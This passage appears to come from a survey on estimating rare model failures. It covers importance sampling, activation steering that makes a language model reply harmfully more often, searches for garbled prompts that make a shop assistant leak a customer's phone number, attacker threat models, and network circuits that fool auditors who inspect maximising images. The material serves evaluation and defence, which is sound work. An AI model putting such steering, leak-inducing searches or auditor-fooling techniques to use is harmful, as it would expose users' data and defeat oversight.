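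The experiment differs greatly from testing a deployed chatbot, because nobody would send messages made of random words in a fixed proportion, and developers could easily filter out a single unwanted token. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution in future work. The tester would then have p(x) for whole sentences, but the estimate would apply to real traffic only to the extent that the generative model matched it.

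### A second look at the estimators

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) re-examined these methods on the same models and distributions. For the rarest tokens, both importance samplers often returned exactly zero because they never found an input that produced the target. The original loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. A real tester doesn't know any such rates for failures this rare, so their comparison made the methods look more usable than they are.

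Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates. They also introduced an estimator that applies *multilevel splitting* to activations. It starts with a population of artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. At each level it discards those with the lowest scores, replaces them with copies of the survivors, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores drop below the current threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each level. For example, if half survive each time and the target is reached after 30 levels, the estimated probability is about 1 in a billion.

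When over- and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD beat the new estimator because it tends to overestimate. A tester checking for a catastrophic failure may prefer that bias, but one who has to investigate every alarm may not.

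The new estimator searches through activations instead of texts, so it may count activations that no text can produce, a weakness it shares with synthetic extreme inputs. Its results also depend on the fitted distribution, and a poor fit caused some serious underestimates, mainly for the hexadecimal inputs. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat the estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees.

Even the "true" rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48 per cent. The estimators' errors vary much more than this from token to token, so the noise doesn't explain the overall results, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens unreliable.

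### Weighting replies instead of messages

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate f(x), the chance that the model replies harmfully to a given message x. They keep the message fixed and apply importance weights to the replies. Weighting inputs is difficult partly because nobody knows the exact probability that a customer will send a particular message. But a language model assigns a probability to every token of its replies, so a tester with access to the model can calculate the weights on replies exactly.

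The method needs a second model that gives harmful replies more often. Angell and colleagues make one by *activation steering*. They calculate the difference between the target model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model generates text. To keep the altered model close to the original, they either mix the two models' token probabilities or use the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. With the second option, the later tokens have the same probabilities as under the original model, so only the first few affect the weight.

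Suppose the shop's assistant starts its reply to a certain message with "Sure" 0.02 per cent of the time. Replies that start this way leak an address half the time, and other replies never do. The true leak rate is therefore 1 in 10,000, and 500 ordinary replies would most likely contain no leak. The steered version starts with "Sure" 20 per cent of the time, and the original model writes the rest of each reply. In 500 replies, the shop should expect 100 that start with "Sure" and 50 leaks. Each leak has a weight of 0.0002/0.2, or 0.001, so the estimated leak rate is 50 × 0.001/500, which is again 1 in 10,000.

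Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, using 313 harmful requests with no tricks to get round the model's training. The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies per request and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples it could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is a weak check for the rarest replies, since a reply with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears on average only once among the 10,000 ordinary replies.

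The chance of a harmful reply matters because ordinary sampling can produce one even when choosing the most likely tokens does not. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

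An accurate f(x) for one message may be a poor estimate of f(x) for another message with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for the most harmful of the 25 versions.

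To estimate a failure rate, a tester therefore has to account for both the messages and the replies. The tester could draw messages from a tilted distribution, estimate f(x) for each with a steered model, and then apply the input weights. Angell and colleagues consider this combination possible, and suggest replacing their fixed benchmark with a model of ordinary users' messages to estimate how often harmful replies would occur in practice. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which outside testers often lack, and a second model to judge which replies are harmful.

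### Crashes in simulated traffic

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used importance weights on a much larger scale. Crashes are so rare that a car might need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues shortened the test by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous and then correcting for the added danger.

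Their usage distribution is a simulation in which the other vehicles behave as recorded drivers do. Nearly all traffic in the tilted version still behaves this way, but at selected moments a neural network raises the probability that one nearby vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the tested car. The weight of a test drive is the product, over all its time steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. If a driver would naturally cut in with probability 0.001 and the test raises this to 0.5, a crash on that drive counts as 0.002 of a crash. A second cut-in with the same probabilities reduces the weight to 0.000004.

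Because the factors multiply, changing every vehicle's behaviour at every step would make the weights vary so much between drives that the estimate would be useless. Changing only a few manoeuvres keeps most of the factors at or near 1. A tester who tilts long conversations would face the same difficulty, since a chat also has many steps.

In one experiment by Feng and colleagues, a simulated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32 per cent of the tilted drives, compared with 0.000016 per cent in natural traffic, so the raw crash rate was about 20,000 times too high. Applying the weights corrected this. Estimating the crash rate to within roughly 30 per cent took about 91,000 tilted drives and would have taken 190 million natural ones. The weighted results also matched natural traffic in the speed differences at impact and in the mix of crash types, which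 raw counts can badly distort, as in the shop example.

They checked these results against 234 million drives in natural traffic, which at that crash rate would include only about 37 crashes. The agreement on the total is therefore good evidence, but the reference figures for individual crash types are based on few crashes.

Feng and colleagues also let the network learn from drives that it had itself made more dangerous, and the result again shows how favouring dangerous drives too strongly can mislead. The crash rate in the test rose as training went on, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate fell below the true rate. They avoided this by collecting the training drives with a rule that stayed fixed as the network learned. A tester who judges a set of extreme inputs by how many failures it produces could easily mistake a higher failure count for a better test in the same way.

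The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, adding virtual traffic to what its sensors detected. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, each track would have required more than 20 million drives.

Later studies use the same approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) again defines the crash rate as an average over natural traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also makes only the most critical nearby vehicle more dangerous, leaves the others to drive naturally, and gives each drive its own weight.

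In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues combine the weighted test with one that resembles a driving-licence examination. The car has to handle a set list of situations, such as following another vehicle or reacting to a cut-in, at several levels of risk. They include this second test partly because another study found that over 90 per cent of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that a tester who looked only at extreme situations would miss most of the crashes, though it doesn't mean that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, since most driving takes place in them. In *Part II* (2026), a real car on a test track crashed with virtual vehicles in a variety of ways, consistent with the crashes in the simulation.

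All these estimates depend on how well the simulated traffic matches real traffic. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles' manoeuvres and the shape of the road but left out weather, so their crash rate doesn't include crashes caused by fog or ice. They also assumed that other vehicles finish every lane change in one second, which is much faster than most drivers do. The natural and the tilted simulation both use this assumption, so their agreement isn't evidence that it is reasonable. If a car crashes only because another vehicle moved across in one second, the weighted estimate still includes that crash, although a real driver might never have caused it.

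## Which generated inputs count as valid tests

A simulated car might crash only because another vehicle changed lanes in one second, which may never happen on a real road. Importance weights are calculated on the assumption that the simulated traffic is correct, so testers can't use them to decide whether to keep that failure, and someone has to judge whether the lane change itself is a valid input.

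### Likely, valid and recognisable

People who judge test inputs often mix up three standards. An input is *likely* if users send inputs like it reasonably often. It is *valid* if it could occur, the system is meant to handle it, and someone can state the right response. It is *recognisable* if a person can tell what it is.

| Input | Likely? | Valid? | Recognisable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my parcel?", sent to the shop's assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
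| A question to the assistant about import duty on a harpsichord | No | Yes | Yes |
| A photograph of a car, sent to a classifier of animals | No | No | Yes |
| A black photograph taken with the lens covered, sent to a classifier of skin lesions | Yes, now and then | No | No |
| A jumbled message that makes the assistant reveal a phone number | Only if someone attacks it | Yes | No |

A tester who discards every unlikely input will discard the harpsichord question and miss the rare failures that the test was meant to find. Whether an input is valid also depends on the system being tested. The black photograph has no right answer if the skin classifier must name a condition, but if the classifier can ask for another photograph, that is a right answer.

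*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which inputs can differ from the training data. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but keep their labels, as when a model trained on handwritten digits receives typed ones. The typed digits may be unlikely, but they are still valid. In a *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to a new category, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives an aeroplane, for which it has no correct label.

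### A generative model as the judge

Programs that generate tests for image classifiers usually start from a real image with a known label and change it until the classifier's answer changes. Many of them never check whether the changed image is still a valid input. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) used a generative model to check the images produced by three such programs: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They ran the programs on four classifiers of handwritten digits and four classifiers of house numbers in street photographs.

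Their main check was a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then estimates the original pixels from it. They trained it on the same images as the classifiers. An image that resembles the training data should get a high *reconstruction probability*, because the network can rebuild it well. To set a threshold, the researchers also ran the autoencoder on images plainly wrong for the task, such as clothing for the digit classifiers, and chose the value that best separated the two sets. The check's error rates on these sets were between 0.3 and 6.2 per cent.

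On average, the autoencoder rejected 42 per cent of the generated tests as invalid. It rejected every test that DeepConcolic generated. Of the images DeepXplore generated for the digit classifiers, it rejected over 90 per cent of those with a patch pasted over them, but under 1 per cent of those with changes to small random squares.

The rejected images also distorted a common measure of how thorough a test is. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates beyond a set level. On a digit classifier with 52 units, 100 of DeepXplore's accepted images activated 36 units, and adding 100 rejected ones raised the total to 42. A tester aiming for high coverage therefore has a reason to keep bad images. Across all the classifiers, programs and four versions of the measure, the rejected images gave coverage at least as high as the accepted ones in 72 per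 cent of comparisons. That figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no accepted images.

Dola and colleagues then added the reconstruction probability to the score that DeepXplore maximizes, as other searches add a term for realism. From the same starting images, the new version found 5.6 times as many failures on accepted images for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time to find one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Coverage by accepted images was at least as high as before.

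The new search produced no rejected images, but only because the same autoencoder guided the search and evaluated the results. A search that raises an autoencoder's score can also exploit its mistakes, just as the fooling images exploited the mistakes of classifiers. A fairer check would use a different model to evaluate the images, and the results can change with the model used. PixelCNN++, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, rejected every DLFuzz image of a handwritten digit. The autoencoder had rejected between 36 and 46 per cent of those images for three of the classifiers and under 1 per cent for the fourth.

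### People as judges

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, had people judge validity instead. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the classifier's labels, so their definition combines validity with recognisability. They kept realism separate, since a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

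The study compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative model, which then produces the image. DeepJanus turns a digit into a set of curves, bends them and redraws the digit. Every image had caused a classifier to give an answer other than the original label. Each generator supplied 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of house numbers. All except DeepJanus also supplied 20 ImageNet images.

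The researchers hired 220 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. For each image, two of them each chose a label or said that the image didn't belong. The table shows the share of images judged valid, leaving out those on which the two disagreed.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 77% | 90% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 96% | 100% |
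| Sinvad | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 61% | – |

Sinvad's 60 per cent figure is based on only ten photographs, because the assessors disagreed about the other ten. All the images for each task also started from a single category, the digit 5 or a pizza, so other categories might give different results.

A recognisable image can be a bad test if its correct label has changed. People judged 90 per cent of Sinvad's house numbers valid, but only 9 per cent of the valid ones still showed the original 5. If the search has turned a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the classifier is right but the test wrongly records a failure. Across the five generators, an average of only 38 per cent of the valid house numbers kept their label. DLFuzz kept the label on 99 per cent of its handwritten digits, probably because it makes very small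 changes.

Riccio and Tonella also ran two automatic checks on the same images, SelfOracle and a method by Dola and colleagues. Both use an autoencoder, but SelfOracle sets its threshold from the training data alone. On average, the checks agreed with people 78 per cent of the time, which the researchers call a good match.

Their published counts support a less favourable reading, because people judged most of the images valid and a check that accepted everything would have agreed with them almost 90 per cent of the time. People had recognised about four in five of the images that the two checks rejected. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues' method accepted all 18 images that people considered invalid and rejected 65 of the 75 that they considered valid.

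The real digit images all have a completely black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unlike the autoencoder's training data, even though people can still read the digit. With photographs, the checks made the opposite error and accepted every image, including incoherent patchworks generated by Sinvad. The autoencoders had learned so many textures and edges from ImageNet that they could reconstruct almost any image.

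The 42 per cent Dola and colleagues report is therefore best read as the share of tests that differ from the training data in ways an autoencoder detects. It doesn't mean that 42 per cent have no right answer. In the later study, their method accepted only 37 per cent of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, but people recognised every digit on which they agreed with one another.

### Why a likelihood is a poor check

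Dola and colleagues chose their datasets partly to avoid a known fault in generative models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that these models often assign a higher likelihood to data from other datasets than to their own training data.

A model called Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Likelihood was measured in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The new photographs needed 3.46 bits on average, and the house numbers needed 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of 2^3,300 in likelihood. Two other kinds of generative model, one of them a variational autoencoder, had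 the same fault. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the animals and vehicles.

Simplicity explains much of this. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) summarises later work by Serrà and colleagues, which found that images that compress into small files tend to get high likelihoods. The 2026 paper confirms the same bias in a newer type of image generator. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports it for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Completely flat stretches got the highest likelihood, so a tester who kept only the most likely recordings would keep flat ones.

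Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the preference for simple data with a short formula. If a model p receives data from a distribution q, then

average log-likelihood = −KL(q‖p) − H(q).

The first term is the divergence between the data and the model. H(q) is the *entropy* of the data, which measures how varied and unpredictable they are. Suppose a model's own data have a divergence of 0.1 and an entropy of 3, while some foreign data have a divergence of 1 and an entropy of 1. The average log-likelihoods are −3.1 for the model's own data and −2 for the foreign data. The foreign data have ten times the divergence, but their average log-likelihood is still higher because they vary less.

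These models never generate the foreign images to which they give such high likelihoods. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why. For images, a likelihood is a density, which is probability per unit of volume, and a region can have a high density but almost no volume. For example, suppose a model spreads nearly all its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and puts one millionth of it into an interval one billionth wide. The density in that interval is 1,000 times as high, but only one sample in a million will come from it. A tester will therefore hardly ever see such inputs by sampling from the model, but may quickly find them by searching for high likelihood.

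*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a model that has learned the data perfectly can rank inputs in an arbitrary order, because density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose an image's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If a program stores the square of the brightness instead, the darkest tenth of the images fall between 0 and 0.01, and the brightest tenth between 0.81 and 1. The darkest tenth now have a density 19 times as high as the brightest tenth, although the images are the same.

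Some researchers look for *typical* inputs instead of likely ones. If an input consists of 10,000 random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its length is almost always close to 100. The all-zero input has the highest density but a length of 0, so it is extremely untypical. Li and colleagues point out that this depends on measuring length. The average of the numbers is usually close to 0, so the all-zero input looks typical by that measure.

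Other repairs compare two likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on its likelihood among foreign inputs divided by its likelihood in ordinary use. In the formula above, entropy affects both likelihoods equally, so it cancels out on average. But the tester must first specify what foreign inputs look like, and the comparison may miss kinds the tester didn't think of.

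Flow-based models can assign higher likelihood to unusual inputs than to ordinary ones, and this problem remains open. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, adds more noise to an input the less it resembles a stored set of ordinary examples. This restores the expected order on standard benchmarks, even when the model receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. That result suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples.

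### Judging messages

Text avoids the problem of how the data are recorded, because a sequence of tokens has a probability instead of a density. But a low probability doesn't make a message foreign. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with equal numbers of dog and cat pictures, covering 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that learned the frequency of each breed would rate any dog a hundred times less likely than any cat, even though dogs are just as common overall. Similarly, customers can word a complaint in far more ways than a thank-you note, so each complaint gets a lower probability even if complaints are just as common. Judging messages by their kind avoids this, but someone has to define the kinds.

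The fluency scores in prompt searches are likelihoods too. In 2025 Graham and colleagues accepted only prompts whose cross-entropy fell within a set range. The lower limit matters as well as the upper, because a message that repeats "parcel" two hundred times soon becomes very easy to predict and gets an excellent score, as the flat brain recordings did. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) applies likelihood ratios to fine-tuned language models. The shop could compare a message's probability under a model trained on its own customers' messages with its probability under a general model, so that a well-written sonnet would not pass merely for being fluent.

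A text classifier's confidence is not a substitute for checking whether an input is valid. Li and colleagues tested a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and set the confidence threshold to accept 95 per cent of its usual inputs. At that threshold, it also accepted about 96 per cent of the sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI, and 83 per cent of those from another, QNLI. Accepting the SNLI pairs is an error if the goal is to detect data from other datasets, but it should not count as one if the goal is to detect invalid inputs, because SNLI asks the same kind of question and its pairs have right answers.

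Human ratings are evidence only about the question the raters were asked. Graham and colleagues asked raters about fluency, and Cardoso and colleagues asked how clearly a prompt showed what a feature responds to. Neither group asked whether anyone would send such a prompt to a deployed system. The shop could ask two employees whether a customer might have written a given message and how the assistant should reply. If they can't agree on a reply, the message is a poor basis for counting failures.

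Testers could use language models to answer the same two questions much more cheaply. Many safety tests already use them to grade replies, as Baek and colleagues did in 2026. Grading a reply is a different task from judging whether the *request* was valid, so good results on one don't carry over to the other. Testers would need to compare a model's validity judgments with people's. Following the image study, they should compare the model's agreement rate with that of a judge who accepts everything, and look separately at the messages the model rejects. A separate issue is whether the tested model itself detects that a prompt is unnatural, which affects how it behaves in the test.

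### Messages from attackers

All these checks would reject the jumbled message that makes the shop's assistant reveal a phone number, but the deployed assistant could still receive it. If an attacker posts the message on a forum, thousands of people can paste it into the chat the next day, even though it never appeared in last month's traffic.

Nobody can say how a helpful assistant should answer a jumbled message, but the assistant must not reveal another customer's number, whatever message it receives. Many safety rules are prohibitions of this kind. Any input that someone can send is a valid test of a prohibition, whereas a test of a task such as reading a digit needs an input with a right answer.

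A tester who justifies a test by saying that someone might attack the model should state who the attacker is, what they can change, what they know about the model, how many attempts they get and what they gain. Without these details, the same argument could justify any test. The search against the shop's assistant used the exact probability of a leak after each of thousands of changes in wording. A visitor sees only the replies, and the shop might lock an account after 50 strange messages. The visitor could still run the search on a similar open model and paste in the result. To check whether this works, the tester can repeat the search with only the information and number of attempts that a visitor would have. If no such search succeeds, the original result mainly shows a risk from people with access to the model itself.

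Stating the threat may also reveal an easier attack. If a visitor can get the number by claiming to be the customer's husband, he doesn't need a jumbled input. The shop should test that lie first.

Riccio and Tonella make a similar distinction for images. They consider changes to individual pixels more relevant to security testing than to ordinary testing, because such changes rarely occur in the field unless a camera is faulty. DLFuzz makes such changes, and its images did best with the human assessors. The images are recognisable and most have a right answer. But in a closed warehouse nobody can alter a scanner's pixels, and anyone wanting to misdirect a parcel could stick a different label on it.

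Dola and colleagues suggest placing a validity check in front of the deployed classifier, so that the combined system returns an error for any input the check rejects. Static and jumbled images then become valid tests of that system, because the right response to them is an error. The tester would also need to try very simple inputs, such as a blank image, because these might pass a check that relied on likelihood alone.

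## Whether maximising inputs explain behaviour on ordinary inputs

Suppose the shop accepts the jumbled message as a valid test. Because the message is full of code fragments, an engineer concludes that the assistant leaks when customers paste code into the chat, and she blocks code. She has assumed that the highest-scoring input shows what raises the score in ordinary use. Erhan and colleagues made much the same assumption about units in 2009, when they suggested that a unit's maximising image could be a good first guide to what the unit does.

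The most direct tests of this assumption used image classifiers and date from before 2025. The evidence from language models is newer but more mixed.

### A circuit that changes the picture

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a method of picturing units unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They tried to do this for activation maximisation, using Inception-V1, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. They took its output units for feathers and doughnuts, and aimed to build a new unit that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its maximising image.

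A small extra classifier was trained to tell photographs from the images that activation maximisation produces. Its output, z, is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The task is easy because the search starts from random noise and its images don't resemble photographs at any stage. The classifier correctly classified 99.49 per cent of new images.

If D is the activation of the doughnut unit and F that of the feather unit, the new unit's activation is

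max(0, D − kz) + max(0, F + kz − k),

where k is a constant at least as large as D or F can get. Suppose k is 100 and an image gives D = 5 and F = 30. If the image is a photograph, z is 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 30, the feather activation. If the image comes from a search, z is 0, so the first term is 5 and the second is 0. The search therefore climbs towards doughnuts, and the feather unit has no influence on it.

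Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit to every output unit, so that each unit's maximising image was that of another class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent because the extra classifier made some mistakes. With a slightly different circuit, the maximising image became the Mona Lisa.

They also found a method that needs no extra classifier. Maximising images usually produce much higher activations than photographs do, so they gave another network, ResNet-50, extra parts that switch on only when activations are higher than any photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly the same maximising image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

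A company could use either method to stop an auditor who relies on maximising images from finding out what its model has learned. Geirhos and colleagues say this scenario may rarely be plausible. They built the circuits mainly to show that a network's maximising images can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

### The same check on an unmodified network

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in a network that nobody has tampered with, an ordinary Inception-V1. If the maximising image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the researchers ranked the units by activation and calculated how well the rankings for two images agreed. They rescaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs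 of different classes scored 0.

Through the first two thirds of the layers, maximising images scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of their own class, meaning that a maximising image for cats was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was. The scores rose only in the last third. A difference in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, would matter little, but the scores were also low in layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects.

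A reviewer asked whether maximising images scored low because they are off-distribution. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still agreed with each other far more than maximising images agreed with ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores, but maximising images may be much further from ImageNet than either collection, which could explain them.

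The check covered only output units, for ten classes in one network, so other networks may give different results. Passing it wouldn't prove that a maximising image is a good explanation. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit may respond only to the grass. A realistic maximising image of a cow in a field would pass the check, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

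### Two functions with the same highest point

A better search would not remove the problem, because a function's maximum and minimum don't determine its other values. The two functions below take a single input between 0 and 1, and the graph of each consists of five points joined by straight lines.

| Input | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
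| Second function | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Both functions have their lowest value, 0, at 0.2 and their highest value, 1, at 0.8. But at 0.5 the first is almost at its minimum and the second almost at its maximum. Someone who knows only the highest and lowest points can do no better than guess 0.5 there, and will be wrong by 0.49 either way. (Geirhos and colleagues use a similar pair in their proof, but with flat tops and bottoms. The slight slopes here give each function a single highest and a single lowest point.)

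A perfect search for the maximum would return the same input for both functions, but they can fail at different rates on users' inputs. If an output above 0.5 counts as a failure and users' inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first function fails on 35 per cent of them and the second on 65 per cent. If every user sends 0.5 instead, the rates are 0 and 100 per cent.

According to the theorem, this can happen with any function a neural network can compute, apart from the exceptions below. For any rule that predicts a function from its extremes, some function with the same extremes will differ from the prediction by at least half the range on some input. Guessing the halfway value everywhere is never off by more than that. Knowing the extremes isn't even enough to be sure whether the value on a given input is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are very simple functions,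 such as a straight line with one input. Functions known to change slowly enough are also an exception, but only to the result about which extreme is nearer.

This is a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces functions that are so hard to predict.

### What people can predict from examples

People can predict something about real units from their maximising images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units from Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

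Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent of the time with natural ones. They were also almost four seconds faster with natural images. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and participants who saw no reference images did little better. When a second group saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for natural ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it.

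These results don't contradict the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee. They also come from an easy version of the task. The researchers wanted participants to do as well as possible, so one of the two photographs was always among the unit's strongest activators and the other among its weakest. The experiment didn't test how well people predict the intermediate activations that most photographs produce. The natural reference images also had an advantage because they came from the same dataset as the photographs in the question. A tester who cares about ordinary use can get the same advantage by taking examples from real traffic.

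### Misleading natural examples

Natural examples can mislead too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet to change which photographs activated its units most while keeping its answers the same. For the units they display from the last layer they attacked, pictures of other things replaced almost all the top photographs, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another version, they made goldfish pictures some or all of the top photographs for many units.

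The synthetic maximising images hardly changed. One still suggested that its unit responded to cats, although most of the unit's top photographs now showed goldfish. Nanfack and colleagues warn that this doesn't make synthetic images more trustworthy, because they hadn't tried to manipulate the synthetic images.

The goldfish attack preserved much of the units' behaviour on other photographs. Nanfack and colleagues ranked a set of images by how strongly they activated each unit, and the rankings before and after the attack had an average correlation of 0.65. The top ten images are a tiny part of what a unit responds to, so an attacker can replace them and leave much of the rest in place.

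The highest natural activations can also be misleading when nobody has interfered. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) found that an ordinary classifier's "Siberian husky" output was extremely high for pictures of several dogs pulling a sled, which belong to a different category, and was also high for snowy backgrounds. The location of the highest activation within an image can mislead too. In an example from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), a feature labelled "Despair" had its highest activation on a patch of floor, although it was driven by spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

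### Evidence from language models

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the original. In 89 per cent of cases, at least one text in a batch of eight activated the feature. For 30 per cent of the features, the best text activated the feature more strongly than any passage in the researchers' collection of ordinary text. But the descriptions of features that another language model wrote from these texts were worse than those based on ordinary passages. Natural examples also worked better than synthetic ones in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

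Synthetic texts did better on a different task. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors for known concepts, similar to the one Angell and colleagues used to make harmful replies more frequent. A judge model read eight texts that strongly activated a vector, then picked the vector's concept from a list of ten. It was right 95.8 per cent of the time with synthetic texts and 61.4 per cent with the passages that activated the vector most strongly in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. A collection of that size may contain few passages that activate a given vector strongly. Picking one concept out of ten is also easier than describing exactly when a feature will activate.

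Cardoso and colleagues add that a search can separate things that always occur together in ordinary text, such as a subject and the language people write about it in. Ordinary examples leave it unclear which of the two causes the response, just as the photograph of a bird on a branch leaves it unclear whether the bird or the branch does.

Some features activate most strongly on input unrelated to their usual meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes features whose activation on the marker at the start of every text can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. One of them otherwise responds to money and finance, and the researchers could still use it to steer the model's output towards that subject. Someone who looked only at this feature's maximum would conclude that it detects the start of a text.

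Researchers often test a description of a unit by checking whether it predicts the unit's activations on new text. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described each unit from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to sort 20 new passages into active and inactive ones. It was right 87 per cent of the time for a network in which only a few units are active at once. This was 43 per cent better than for a conventional network of similar quality, which implies an accuracy of about 61 per cent for the conventional network, only somewhat above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Strongly activating passages were more likely to be among the 20, so the test also over-represented extreme inputs.

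A good score on such a test doesn't prove that a description captures something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from language models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. Researchers can test descriptions more thoroughly by checking them against all inputs, not only those that produce the strongest activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for two image networks. They used importance sampling to choose which images to show human raters, which cost about one thirtieth as much as choosing images uniformly at random.

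### What an observed failure still proves

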